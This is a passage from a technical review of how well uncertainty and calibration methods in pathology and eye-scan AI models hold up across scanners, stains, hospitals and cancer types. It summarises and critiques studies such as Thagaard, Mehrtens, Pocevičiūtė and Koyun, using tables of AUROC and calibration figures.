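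On one of the scanners, the small network labelled 21% of cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. Methods that estimate class frequency from a model's outputs gave estimates of only 4% to 9%, because they treated the scanner's effect as a change in the patients. Each scanner was used on a different set of patients, with 50 cases per scanner, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the scanner's effect. It also measured only decisions and ranking, not how accurate the predicted probabilities were.

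### Simulated tissue and simulated stains

Computer graphics allow even tighter control than rescanning. For *Arctique*, Franzen, Winklmayr and colleagues (2024) built artificial colon tissue in 3D software. The program models the glands, fills them and the surrounding tissue with cells, cuts a virtual slice, stains it and renders an image. Because the program places every cell, the correct outlines are exact. A researcher can render the same scene again with a weaker stain or a thicker section.

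One study trained convolutional networks to outline and classify cells and tested four ways to estimate uncertainty: softmax confidence, test-time augmentation, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble. Changes to the images and errors in the training labels both raised predictive entropy with all four methods. Mutual information rose mostly with the image changes, while the average entropy of the separate predictions rose mostly with the label errors, as the theory of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty predicts. This is encouraging, but a rise in average uncertainty doesn't show that the networks became uncertain about the particular cells they got wrong.

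Recolouring real images changes the stain's appearance but keeps the tissue authentic. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) randomly divided 1,224 images of oral tissue among five virtual laboratories, each with its own colours: the original stain, a pale stain, a dark stain, extra eosin or extra haematoxylin. They trained an 18-layer convolutional network on four laboratories and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every laboratory with three random starts.

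The experiment compares two common ways to deal with stain differences. Stain normalisation converts every image to one reference palette, while colour augmentation randomly varies the colours during training so that the network learns to depend on them less. The experiment also tests several training methods that make a network's features or predictions more alike across laboratories.

| Method | AUROC for cancer | Calibration error | Calibration slope |
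|---|---|---|---|
| Colour augmentation | 0.894 | 0.150 | 0.44 |
| Macenko stain normalisation | 0.865 | 0.177 | 0.42 |
| MixStyle (mixes feature statistics of different images) | 0.883 | 0.122 | 0.59 |
| MMD (aligns features of different laboratories) | 0.889 | 0.090 | 0.64 |
| SICA (Hua and Zhou's method) | 0.906 | 0.120 | 0.99 |

The calibration error here is an ECE that compares the stated probability of cancer with the actual share of cancers, so the values are not directly comparable with those based on softmax confidence. The slope shows whether the probabilities are too extreme. It is the b in the fitted formula

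logit of the true probability = a + b × logit of the stated probability

A slope of 1 is ideal. With a slope of 0.44 and a = 0, a stated probability of 0.95 should really be 0.79.

Normalisation did worse than augmentation on all three measures. Among the other methods, better diagnostic performance did not always come with better calibration. MMD had almost the same AUROC as plain augmentation but a 40% lower calibration error. SICA, which trains the network to give matching predictions for two recoloured copies of an image, had the best AUROC and an almost ideal slope, but a higher calibration error than MMD. Hua and Zhou explain that MMD's scores are less confident overall, which lowers the error without making the probabilities better scaled.

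These effects on confidence are not very stable. When Hua and Zhou switched to equal-width bins, SICA had the lowest calibration error instead. MixStyle lowered the error from 0.150 to 0.122 in the main comparison but raised it from 0.106 to 0.127 in a separate test of SICA's components. A developer who adopts one of these methods for its AUROC would therefore need to check calibration separately.

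Some of the miscalibration may come from the mix of images used in training rather than from the stain. The network was trained on cancerous and healthy images in equal proportion, but 76% of the images in the collection show cancer. By Bayes' rule, this difference alone would make an otherwise perfect network understate the odds of cancer by a factor of about three. Every method in the comparison did understate the probability of cancer.

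Normalisation probably lowers AUROC because colour carries diagnostic information. A simple model given only colour statistics still reached an AUROC of 0.725. Two other normalisation methods, Reinhard and Vahadane, also did worse than augmentation, with AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.827. Making the augmentation four times stronger left the AUROC at 0.894. The calibration comparison did not include these three variants, so it does not show whether stronger augmentation makes confidence more reliable.

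Hua and Zhou then tested two of their networks on real images from 150 patients at other institutions. The AUROC fell from about 0.95 on held-out images from the training laboratories to 0.58 with augmentation and 0.50 with SICA. They attribute the drop mainly to higher magnification, which made the cells look about twice as large. The calibration results above therefore concern only colour and provide little evidence about a hospital whose microscope and patients also differ.

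### Familiar and unfamiliar scanners at five clinics

In *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022) studied scanner changes using 50 lymph-node slides from five Dutch clinics, which had three makes of scanner between them. Specialists had outlined the spread of breast cancer on the slides. The researchers divided the clinics in two ways.

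In the weak split, the three home clinics between them used all three scanners, and the two external clinics used one of these, a 3DHistech machine, so only the clinics were new. In the strong split, all three home clinics used 3DHistech scanners and the external clinics used Philips and Hamamatsu machines, so the scanners were new as well.

They trained 34-layer convolutional networks to label tiles as tumour or healthy. A tile counted as tumour if the outlined area covered more than a quarter of it, and they left out tiles with less coverage because their labels are less reliable. They compared a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation and variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each network weight and draws several networks from those ranges. They also tested a five-network ensemble of each, making eight methods, and trained every method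 from five random seeds. They applied dropout after each block of the network, whereas Thagaard and colleagues had applied it only before the last layer.

The main measure was the area under the accuracy-reject curve, which is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. The accuracy used was balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on tumour and healthy tiles, so that the many healthy tiles would not dominate. The results for the strong split were as follows.

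| Method | Area, home | Area, external | ECE, home | ECE, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.906 | 0.940 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Ensemble | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.886 | 0.961 | 0.014 | 0.047 |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.905 | 0.963 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.932 | 0.961 | 0.016 | 0.058 |
| Test-time augmentation ensemble | 0.933 | 0.955 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
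| Variational inference | 0.895 | 0.964 | 0.017 | 0.049 |
| Variational ensemble | 0.896 | 0.974 | 0.017 | 0.061 |

The test-time augmentation ensemble ranked first in the home results, so a developer relying on those results would have chosen it, but it ranked seventh out of eight at the external clinics. The variational ensemble ranked first at the external clinics, up from sixth at home.

The ECE at least doubled for every method. At the external clinics, the variational ensemble had the best area but the worst ECE, while the single network had the worst area but the best ECE. The plain ensemble was no better calibrated there than a single network, and the variational ensemble was worse calibrated than variational inference alone. These external results hardly support the conclusion by Mehrtens and colleagues that ensembles often improve calibration.

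Every method had a larger area at the external clinics, and Mehrtens and colleagues trace this to one clinic whose slides contained unusually large tumours. Many of its tiles were solid tumour, which the networks classify easily, and few lay on a tumour's edge. The single network's area was 0.954 at this clinic and 0.893 at the other external one. But the network's typical balanced accuracy on a slide fell from 0.80 at home to 0.74 at the external clinics. A pooled score can therefore improve because the tiles are easier, even though the network is less accurate on a typical slide.

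Abstention, or rejecting the most uncertain tiles, raised accuracy on the remaining tiles at both home and external clinics. Most of the gain came from rejecting about the first 20%, so a laboratory that sent half its tiles to a pathologist would gain little accuracy over one that sent 20%. Test-time augmentation was the least dependable method for abstention. At the external clinics of the weak split, its accuracy stopped improving once half the tiles had been rejected.

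In the weak split, the ECE rose from 0.019–0.026 at the home clinics to 0.029–0.032 at the external clinics, a much smaller increase than in the strong split. New scanners are a plausible reason for the difference. But the two splits also used different training and test clinics, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patients or the staining laboratory.

The ranking of the methods is also uncertain because the home test set contained only two slides per clinic. When Mehrtens and colleagues held out each clinic in turn, the variational ensemble ranked first at one external clinic and last at another. The study gives good evidence that a method's rank on the home test set does not hold at external clinics, but weak evidence for preferring any one method.

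Doctors need an answer for the whole slide, so a further experiment used 322 colorectal cancer slides to predict microsatellite instability, a sign that a tumour cannot repair certain DNA errors. Sixty slides from two external centres formed the test set. A network that learned how much weight to give each tile reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.62 for averaging the most confident tile predictions. Rejecting uncertain slides raised accuracy here too. Ensembles did better than single networks, but Monte Carlo dropout gave no improvement.

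### A different collagen stain

Stains other than H&E can vary even more between laboratories. In *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement*, Wojciechowska, Malacrino and colleagues (2026) studied 686 liver slides from four cohorts and more than 20 sites. All the laboratories had used Sirius Red, which colours collagen, the main protein in scar tissue. Some had added a green, blue or purple dye to show other parts of the tissue, so slides of the same organ could look very different.

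They trained ensembles of ten small U-Nets, a type of convolutional network that labels every pixel, to outline the collagen. They scored the results by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Their main results are a Dice score of 0.83 to 0.90 and a proposal to mark a prediction as unreliable when its epistemic uncertainty is above about 0.002.

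Those Dice scores come from the cohorts that supplied the training data. On the fourth cohort, which Wojciechowska and colleagues kept out of training, their three network designs scored only 0.54 to 0.59. The scanner model probably isn't the cause, because one of the training cohorts used the same Hamamatsu model at the same resolution. The stain is a more plausible cause, because the held-out slides had a combination of dyes that the training slides didn't. But the patients also differed, with many in the held-out cohort having liver cancer, and the labelled tiles came from only five cases.

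The uncertainty did not reflect this loss. Wojciechowska and colleagues calculated each pixel's epistemic uncertainty as the variance of its ten predicted probabilities.

| Cohort | Dice score | Mean epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| CALM (training) | 0.834 | 0.002 |
| PREV (training) | 0.864 | 0.001 |
| UK-AIH (training) | 0.795 | 0.001 |
| HepaT1ca (held out) | 0.555 | 0.002 |

These figures are for one ensemble trained on all three training cohorts. On the held-out cohort, its outlines were far less accurate, but its mean uncertainty was the same as on CALM. The ensemble's networks seem to have made many of the same mistakes.

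Wojciechowska and colleagues took the 0.002 cut-off from the averages in this table and did not test whether it separates good outlines from bad ones, although they could have done so on the 151 labelled tiles from the held-out cohort. Nobody has therefore shown that it works at an independent site. Averaging also hides local disagreement. If half the networks gave a pixel a probability of 0 and the other half gave 1, its variance would be 0.25, but a tile with 0.8% of such pixels would average only 0.002 if the networks agreed on the rest.

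The uncertainty maps may still help with local faults. In one example, the networks' predictions differed at an air bubble, which stood out clearly on the map. This doesn't imply that the maps would also work for a different dye, which affects every pixel rather than a small patch of the image.

### Eye scans with damaged slices

*Uncertainty-aware multiple-instance learning for reliable classification* (de Vente, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2024) presents UBIX, a method that targets local faults of this kind. It was developed for optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the retina as a stack of slices. Some scanners can track the eye and rescan after a blink, but others leave blank slices. A network trained on few blank slices may give them strong but meaningless scores.

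The basic model is a convolutional network that scores each slice separately for every stage of age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. For each stage, it then takes the highest score from any slice. One damaged slice can therefore decide the result for the whole eye. UBIX measures the uncertainty of each slice with an ensemble of five networks, then either removes the most uncertain slices or lowers their scores. The softer version replaces a slice's score h with

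h′ = h_min + (h − h_min) / (1 + exp(δ(U − γ)))

where U is the slice's uncertainty, h_min is the lowest score in the tuning data, γ is the uncertainty at which the score loses half its height above h_min, and δ controls how suddenly this happens. With h = 4, h_min = −2 and δ = 5, the score drops to 1 when U equals γ, and to −1.5 when U is 0.5 higher. De Vente and colleagues set γ slightly above the highest uncertainty in their tuning scans, all of which came from the familiar scanner.

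The models were trained on 1,937 scans from a Heidelberg machine and tested on 1,184 Topcon scans and 384 Bioptigen scans. Weighted kappa measured agreement with specialists, correcting for chance and penalising errors more when the stages were further apart. The largest differences were on 33 Topcon scans with blinks, where kappa was 0.708 with the softer version of UBIX, 0.479 for the same ensemble without it, and 0.346 for a single network that scored slices separately. A network that processed the whole stack at once scored 0.084 on these scans, although it had scored 0.852 on Heidelberg scans, close to the 0.861 for UBIX.

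The rise from 0.479 to 0.708 is the fairest estimate of what the uncertainty contributed, because the networks were the same and only the treatment of uncertain slices changed, but it comes from just 33 scans. To isolate the cause further, de Vente and colleagues added blank slices, upside-down slices, shadows and noise to scans from the whole Topcon set. In this test, removing uncertain slices entirely protected the result better than lowering their scores. Either approach carries a risk in practice, since a slice may be uncertain because it shows a difficult case of disease.

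A simple change to the network gave much of the same protection. The original version rescaled its internal signals using the average over all the slices in a stack, so a few blank slices could distort the scores of the good ones. When de Vente and colleagues rescaled each slice separately, the network performed much better on the other manufacturers' scans. Adding UBIX to this version made a negligible difference to the overall results, though it still corrected a few scans with rare faults.

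## Lymph-node studies across hospitals, organs and cancer types

Breast cancer often spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit, so pathologists search sections of these nodes for metastases (tumour deposits from a cancer elsewhere in the body). Much of the research on uncertainty in pathology uses this task, partly because two large collections of Dutch lymph-node slides, Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, are public. Cancers of many other organs also spread to lymph nodes, so researchers can change the hospital, the organ where the cancer began or the type of cancer while keeping the surrounding tissue the same.

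### From breast cancer to colon and squamous cancer

Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020), in *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, trained 50-layer convolutional networks to label tiles as tumour or healthy. They used 372 slides from six hospitals for training and tuning. All the tumours on these slides were adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming cells) that had started in the breast.

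The internal test used 129 slides from two of the six hospitals. The external test used 135 slides, also for breast cancer, from a new hospital. A second new hospital supplied 81 slides for colon adenocarcinoma and 60 for squamous cell carcinoma of the head and neck, a cancer of the flat cells that line surfaces such as the mouth.

The study compared a single network, an ensemble of five, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs, and mixup. Mixup trains one network on blends of two images x and their labels y:

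x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, a tumour tile blended with a healthy one gets the label 0.7. Training therefore penalizes confident predictions on images that look partly like each class. The table gives the results for the single network and the ensemble.

| Test slides | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble | Misclassification AUROC, single | Misclassification AUROC, ensemble |
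|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 90.5% | 90.1% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 0.826 | 0.839 |
| External hospital | 94.3% | 94.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| Colon cancer | 79.0% | 78.1% | 11.8% | 7.5% | 0.767 | 0.786 |

Calibration was better at the external hospital than at home, probably because the tiles there were easier. If the single network was overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which puts its average confidence at about 95.4% at home, 96.4% at the external hospital and 90.8% on colon cancer. From home to the external hospital, accuracy rose by 3.8 points and confidence by only 1, so the gap narrowed. On colon cancer, accuracy was 11.5 points lower than at home, but confidence was less than 5 points lower.

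A network whose confidence barely changes will look better calibrated where the tiles are easy. The low ECE at this one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the network would be well calibrated at a hospital with harder tiles.

The networks also became worse at identifying their errors at the external hospital, even though their calibration improved. The single network's misclassification AUROC fell by 0.049 and the ensemble's by only 0.016, which is the study's strongest evidence for ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout identified errors slightly better than the single network on all three sets, but its ECE was higher at the external hospital (2.6%) and on colon cancer (13.3%).

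The colon slides came from a new hospital as well as a new organ, but the hospital is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The squamous slides also came from that hospital, and the single network classified 89.3% of their tiles correctly.

Thagaard and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution detection by measuring how well each method's uncertainty separated squamous tumour tiles from tiles in the external breast-cancer set. The false-positive rates below are for a threshold that catches 95% of the squamous tiles.

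| Method | Accuracy on squamous slides | AUROC for flagging squamous cancer | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.3% | 0.641 | 97.6% |
| Ensemble | 89.7% | 0.732 | 92.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 89.0% | 0.598 | 99.3% |
| Mixup | 87.5% | 0.863 | 47.5% |

The ensemble correctly classified most of the squamous tissue as tumour, but its uncertainty estimates barely indicated that this type of tumour was unfamiliar. Its false-positive rate was 92.6%, only slightly better than the 95% expected from flagging tiles at random. The single network and Monte Carlo dropout did worse than chance. Mixup did much better, but it would still flag almost half the familiar tiles.

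Even mixup's result may be overstated, because the squamous set contained only tumour tiles, while the familiar set also contained healthy ones. A score that is higher on tumour than on healthy tissue would partly separate the two sets, even if it did not respond to squamous cancer in particular.

Some squamous tumours lose most features of their original tissue and can look like adenocarcinoma. Thagaard and colleagues therefore repeated the test on only the five slides whose tumours still looked distinctly squamous. The ensemble's false-positive rate fell to 71.1% and mixup's to 44.6%. Both rates are still too high for routine use.

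### From Dutch to Swedish slides

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, trained five 18-layer convolutional networks on Camelyon16 slides from two Dutch hospitals. They tested the networks on the 129 slides that Thagaard and colleagues used for their internal test, and on 114 slides from a Swedish hospital. Each test set had about 40,000 tiles, half of them tumour.

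The move to Sweden did almost no harm to the diagnosis. A single network's diagnostic AUROC went from 0.975 to 0.968, and its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 went from 91.4% to 91.8%. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues then measured how well different uncertainty scores picked out the mistakes. One was a score of their own, the sample mean uncertainty:

u = 1 − 2(s̄ − 0.5)²

Here s̄ is the average tumour probability over the repeated predictions, so the score is highest when the average is 0.5. Their baseline put a single network's softmax probability into the same formula. The table gives the misclassification AUROC at a threshold of 0.5.

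| Uncertainty score | Dutch slides | Swedish slides |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, single network | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble, sample mean | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.818 | 0.766 |
| Ensemble, variance | 0.824 | 0.768 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.828 | 0.769 |
| Test-time augmentation, sample mean | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, sample mean | 0.626 | 0.622 |

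Mutual information was the best uncertainty score on data from the same source as the training data, but it did worse than plain softmax on the Swedish data. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues conclude that, of the four ways to summarise repeated predictions, only the sample mean generalises to a new hospital.

However, the Swedish figures are inconsistent. With two classes, predictive entropy and the sample mean score both depend only on s̄ and fall steadily as s̄ moves away from 0.5, so they must rank the tiles in the same order and have the same AUROC. In the published tables, their AUROCs match for every method and threshold on the Dutch slides, but for none on the Swedish slides. Some of the Swedish results must come from different predictions or contain an error.

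It isn't clear which results are wrong. If the entropy figure is right, the ensemble did worse than softmax in Sweden on every score. If the sample mean figure is right, the variance and mutual information figures are also in doubt, because they are close to the entropy figure and may share its fault. The study therefore gives little support for choosing one score over another. The softmax baseline doesn't depend on this comparison, and it lost only 0.019.

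Even at face value, the ensemble's advantage over softmax in Sweden was only 0.012. Test-time augmentation came within 0.003 of the ensemble, and a hospital can add it to a commercial model without retraining the model.

### What an AUROC of 0.79 means for a reviewer

The abstract of the Swedish study reports that uncertainty detected "between 70 and 90%" of the model's mistakes. The experiments measured AUROCs rather than a detection rate, and the percentages evidently come from the best AUROCs, which ranged from 0.728 to 0.891 across the hospitals and thresholds in the tables.

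An AUROC of 0.79 measures only how well the uncertainties rank mistakes above right answers. The share of mistakes a laboratory catches also depends on how many tiles it reviews. The following estimates assume that the uncertainties of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Of 1,000 Swedish tiles, the network labels about 918 correctly and 82 incorrectly. If pathologists accept false alarms on 10% of the correctly labelled tiles, they review 92 of those and catch about 36 mistakes, or 44%. To catch 79% of the mistakes, they would have to review about 339 correctly labelled tiles.

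The upper end of the range also comes from a poor classifier. The network labels a tile "tumour" only if its tumour probability is above the threshold, so at 0.9 it misses many tumour tiles with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9. These mistakes are easy to detect because the uncertainty score is high near 0.5. On the Dutch slides, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the ensemble's misclassification AUROC from 0.751 to 0.891 but reduced accuracy from 93.5% to 87.5%. A higher misclassification AUROC can therefore mean that the model makes more easily detected mistakes.

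### Lobular and ductal breast cancer

About 70% of breast cancers are ductal and roughly 10% are lobular. Lobular cancer tends to infiltrate tissue in less obvious patterns, which makes it harder for pathologists to spot. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used lobular cancer to represent subtypes that are rare in training data. They built two test sets from the Swedish slides, each with 3,480 tumour tiles of one subtype. Both sets came from the same hospital and used the same 3,480 healthy tiles, so they differed only in tumour subtype.

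At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 93.9% on the ductal set and 82.3% on the lobular set. Both sets contained the same healthy tiles, so the whole difference comes from missed tumour tiles. The network missed about 23 more per 100 tumour tiles in the lobular set than in the ductal set.

Uncertainty was much worse at identifying mistakes on lobular cancer than on ductal cancer. The ensemble's misclassification AUROC was 0.842 for ductal cancer and 0.678 for lobular cancer, and the softmax values were 0.829 and 0.663. At a threshold of 0.1, where the network was most accurate on lobular cancer, the ensemble's AUROC was only 0.593. Many of the missed tiles must have had a tumour probability close to zero, so the network labelled them healthy with high confidence.

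The lobular tumour tiles came from only 14 slides, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is about six times as large as the change between the Dutch and Swedish slides. Uncertainty estimates could pass a check on a hospital's overall case mix and still give little warning of missed lobular cancers.

### Two different results for dropout

Both studies put a single dropout layer before the last layer, switched off half its units and made 50 predictions per tile. Thagaard and colleagues found that this method detected errors slightly better than softmax on their internal test, with an AUROC of 0.840 against 0.826. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues found it far worse than softmax on the same slides, with an AUROC of 0.626 against 0.798.

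In theory, dropout at this position should make little difference to the ranking, because it leaves most of the network unchanged and only varies which of the final features contribute to the logits. Averaging 50 such predictions should give a result close to the ordinary prediction. The small differences in the Danish-led study fit this expectation, but the large loss in the Swedish one does not.

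Both studies derived the uncertainty score from the average probability, so the score can't explain the conflict. The smaller Swedish network passes fewer features to its last layer, which makes each run noisier, but averaging should remove much of that noise. The studies also looked for different errors. Thagaard and colleagues tested how well each method found its own mistakes, whereas Pocevičiūtė and colleagues appear to have tested how well every method found the mistakes of one ordinary network.

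A fault in the set-up may also explain the very poor Swedish result. In common software, for example, a switch that turns on dropout can also change how the network rescales its internal signals. Nothing in the paper confirms that this happened. But Mehrtens and colleagues, who placed dropout after every block of the network, found that it worked better than a single network for deciding when to abstain at external clinics. The Swedish result is therefore weak evidence against the method in general.

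### Were these models ready for clinical use?

Thagaard and colleagues concluded that such models were "ready for clinical implementation with reliable uncertainty estimates" within the organ and purpose they had been trained for. They added that users should not expect the models to warn them about new abnormalities, and the squamous results clearly support this caution.

The claim of readiness goes too far. It rests on one external hospital, where the tiles were easier than those from the original hospital. In the same discussion, Thagaard and colleagues say that no method was good enough at detecting incorrect predictions, which a laboratory would need for safe abstention. Lobular cancer is also a direct counterexample, because it is breast cancer in a lymph node, which the Swedish study trained its networks to detect. Both studies scored single tiles, while a pathologist has to decide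 whether a whole slide or patient has metastases. A network with a low error rate per tile can still miss a positive slide if its errors fall on the slide's only small tumour.

On this evidence, moving to another hospital may only modestly worsen the ranking of errors when the organ and the common type of cancer stay the same.

### Foundation models at five Dutch hospitals

Pathology laboratories can now use foundation models trained on far more slides than the networks of 2020 and 2022. The most systematic test of their calibration across hospitals, Koyun (2026) in *PRISM*, covers eight models. Seven were trained on pathology images, and the eighth, CLIP, on general images and text from the web.

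Koyun kept each model's weights fixed and trained a logistic regression, called a linear probe, to predict tumour from the features that the model computes for a tile. The tiles came from the five hospitals in Camelyon17. Each hospital supplied 20,000 tiles, half tumour and half healthy, and 14,000 of the 20,000 were for training. Training on one hospital's tiles and testing on another's gives 20 ordered pairs of hospitals, or 160 combinations with the eight models. Koyun repeated all 160 with between 1% and 100% of the training labels.

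With all the labels, diagnosis carried over well to the other hospitals, where the average AUROC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for Virchow2, a model trained on 3.1 million slides. Calibration varied more and depended mainly on the test hospital. When Koyun averaged the ECE by hospital, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.043 across test hospitals and 0.020 across training hospitals. For AUROC, both standard deviations were 0.008. A model can therefore diagnose equally well at two hospitals but be better calibrated at one of them.

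More training labels usually improved calibration at the other hospital. Going from 1% to 100% of the labels lowered the ECE by 0.149 on average, and the ECE tended to rise in only 10 of the 160 combinations. Eight of those ten involved CLIP, which transferred least well.

When the task changed too, calibration instead got worse with more labels. Koyun trained probes to tell two kinds of bowel polyp apart and tested them on tumour in lymph nodes. For four large pathology models, the ECE rose from about 0.23 with 1% of the labels to between 0.44 and 0.49 with all of them. Diagnosis was near chance, as expected for probes trained on a different task.

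One mechanism can explain both results. The probe's training penalizes large weights, and with few labels this penalty outweighs the data, so the probabilities stay near 0.5. More labels let the probe become more confident, which improves calibration if its answers at the new hospital are right and worsens it if they are wrong. Koyun found that a weaker penalty increased the damage in the polyp experiment, which supports this account. The improvement between hospitals may therefore have occurred because the probe became more confident, not because it learned anything about how hospitals differ.

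Temperature scaling fitted at the training hospital followed the same pattern. It worsened the ECE in 16% of the tests between lymph-node hospitals, but in 61% of the tests where the task changed.

In these experiments, exactly 50% of each hospital's tiles contained tumour, so they did not test changes in disease frequency. Each hospital contributed only about ten slides, with most of the tumour on two or three of them, so a hospital that seemed difficult may just have had an unusual slide. Koyun measured calibration but not whether predictions with high uncertainty were more likely to be wrong.

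A hospital also cannot use the results to choose the best-calibrated foundation model, because the calibration figures apply to each model together with its probe, and another probe could reverse the order. On three other datasets, changing the strength of the penalty barely changed the ranking of models by AUROC but completely reshuffled their ranking by ECE.

### Disagreement between foundation models

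An ensemble can also combine different foundation models, which might share fewer errors than five copies of one network. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) built such an ensemble, DICE, from five models. Each model stays frozen and has its own small network that combines the tile features into a prediction for the whole slide. The average of the five predictions gives the diagnosis, and the predictive entropy of that average gives the uncertainty.

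During training, each small network learns from the slide labels and also from a penalty for differing from the other four. If L is the total penalty for a slide and K the number of models, the mutual information I between their predictions obeys

I ≤ (K − 1)L / K²

With five models, the mutual information can't exceed 0.16 × L, so training that reduces L limits how much the models can disagree. Lower disagreement is useful only if the models have become more accurate, because it hides errors when they have learned to make the same mistakes. Tchokponhoue and colleagues acknowledge that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimates.

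DICE was trained on Camelyon16 and tested on Camelyon17. Without an extra term that aligns the models' internal features, its uncertainty tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with a Cliff's Δ of 0.66. This is the probability that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one, minus the probability that it has lower uncertainty, so it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83. Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble separated wrong answers from right ones less well, both in this test and when the two datasets were swapped.

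This is only partly a test at new hospitals, because the two hospitals that supplied Camelyon16 are among the five that supplied Camelyon17. When a model is trained on Camelyon17 and tested on Camelyon16, none of the test images come from a new hospital.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of the mutual training, because DICE's advantage may come simply from using five different foundation models. The ordinary ensemble consisted of five small networks on top of the same foundation model, so all five used the same features. A fairer comparison would average five independently trained networks, each on a different foundation model. Tchokponhoue and colleagues tested that combination for diagnosis and calibration, but left it out of the uncertainty experiments.

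Their test of abstention shows that a fixed uncertainty threshold can fail on new slides even when the slides don't come from a new hospital. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on tuning slides from Camelyon17, then applied it to other slides from the same collection. Abstaining improved every method on the tuning slides, but only the two versions of DICE kept a gain on the test slides. The other methods may have lost theirs because the researchers put every patient with detailed tumour outlines into the test set.

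Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Foundation Models Disagree*, also use disagreement between foundation models, without training them to agree. Their method, CALIFUSE, ranked errors better than simple averaging of five models in seven tasks, but they did not test it separately at an external hospital. When all the models choose the same class, CALIFUSE adopts the most confident model's prediction. This weakness could matter at an external hospital, because a mistake shared by all five models would reach the clinician with more confidence than a plain average would give it.

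### Rare brain tumours

A study of brain and spinal tumours covers many more hospitals. Jin, Shmatko and colleagues (2026), in *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*, trained a classifier for 102 subtypes of these tumours on slides from Heidelberg. The classifier uses features from Prov-GigaPath, a pathology foundation model, along with the patient's age and the tumour's location. They tested it on a further 5,498 slides from ten outside groups of patients on four continents.

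Jin and colleagues call a prediction "high confidence" if the top probability is above 0.5. In Heidelberg, 70% of the test cases passed this threshold, and accuracy was 0.88 on these and 0.46 on the rest. Across the whole study, 50% to 70% of cases were high-confidence, with an accuracy of 0.87. Heidelberg was at the top of that range, so the share was presumably lower in some of the other groups. If accuracy on high-confidence cases held up there too, the model left more cases undecided instead of making more confident mistakes, which is what clinicians would want.

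Hetairos also tended to give low confidence for rare tumours. All 12 subtypes with an average confidence below 0.25 had fewer than 20 training examples. For lobular breast cancer, by contrast, the lymph-node network often made wrong predictions with high confidence. This may be because Hetairos had a separate class for each rare tumour and could spread its probability over many alternatives, while the lymph-node networks had only two classes, "tumour" and "healthy". With only those two, a tumour that resembles healthy tissue would be labelled "healthy" with high confidence. Low confidence did not reliably flag rare tumours in Hetairos either, since its errors favoured the common subtypes and gave them higher confidence.

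### Predicting survival at other centres

Xing, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Anchored Evidential Fusion for Domain-Robust Whole-Slide Survival Analysis*, tested SAEFS, a model that predicts how long a patient will survive, on four outside groups of patients with lung, womb or kidney cancer. SAEFS combines image features with a second model's answers to 12 multiple-choice questions about the slide, such as how abnormal the cells look. The idea is that these descriptions should vary less between hospitals than colours and textures do.

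SAEFS uses evidential learning, which gets an uncertainty from a single prediction. The network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of K survival periods. The belief bₖ in each period and the uncertainty u are then

bₖ = eₖ / S and u = K / S, where S = K + Σₖ eₖ

With four periods and no evidence, S is 4 and u is 1. If the evidence is 12, 2, 1 and 1, S is 20, the beliefs are 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and u falls to 0.20. The network has to learn when to output little evidence, so the formula does not guarantee a high u for a slide from another hospital.

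SAEFS calculates a belief bₖ for each period and an overall uncertainty u, once from the image and once from the answers, then combines the two sets. For each period, it takes the smaller of the two values of bₖ + u and subtracts the smaller u to get the new belief. It then rescales the new beliefs and the smaller u to add up to one. The result can have low uncertainty even when one source is highly uncertain, contrary to what Xing and colleagues say. Suppose there are two periods, the image gives beliefs of 0.8 and 0.1 with u = 0.1, and the answers give no evidence, so u = 1. The combined uncertainty is 0.1, the same as for the image alone. The combined uncertainty does rise when the sources conflict. If the answers instead gave beliefs of 0.1 and 0.8 with u = 0.1, it would be 0.33.

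At the outside centres, SAEFS ranked patients by survival more accurately than the other models did. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of survival a model predicts correctly. SAEFS averaged 0.671, compared with 0.609 for the best model that used only images and 0.562 for the best other model that also used the answers.

The survival probabilities from SAEFS were much less convincing. Its integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over time (lower is better), was 0.299, while the four competing methods that also used the answers scored between 0.237 and 0.250. In all four groups, SAEFS scored worse than a model that gave every patient a 50% chance of survival at every point in time, which would score about 0.25.

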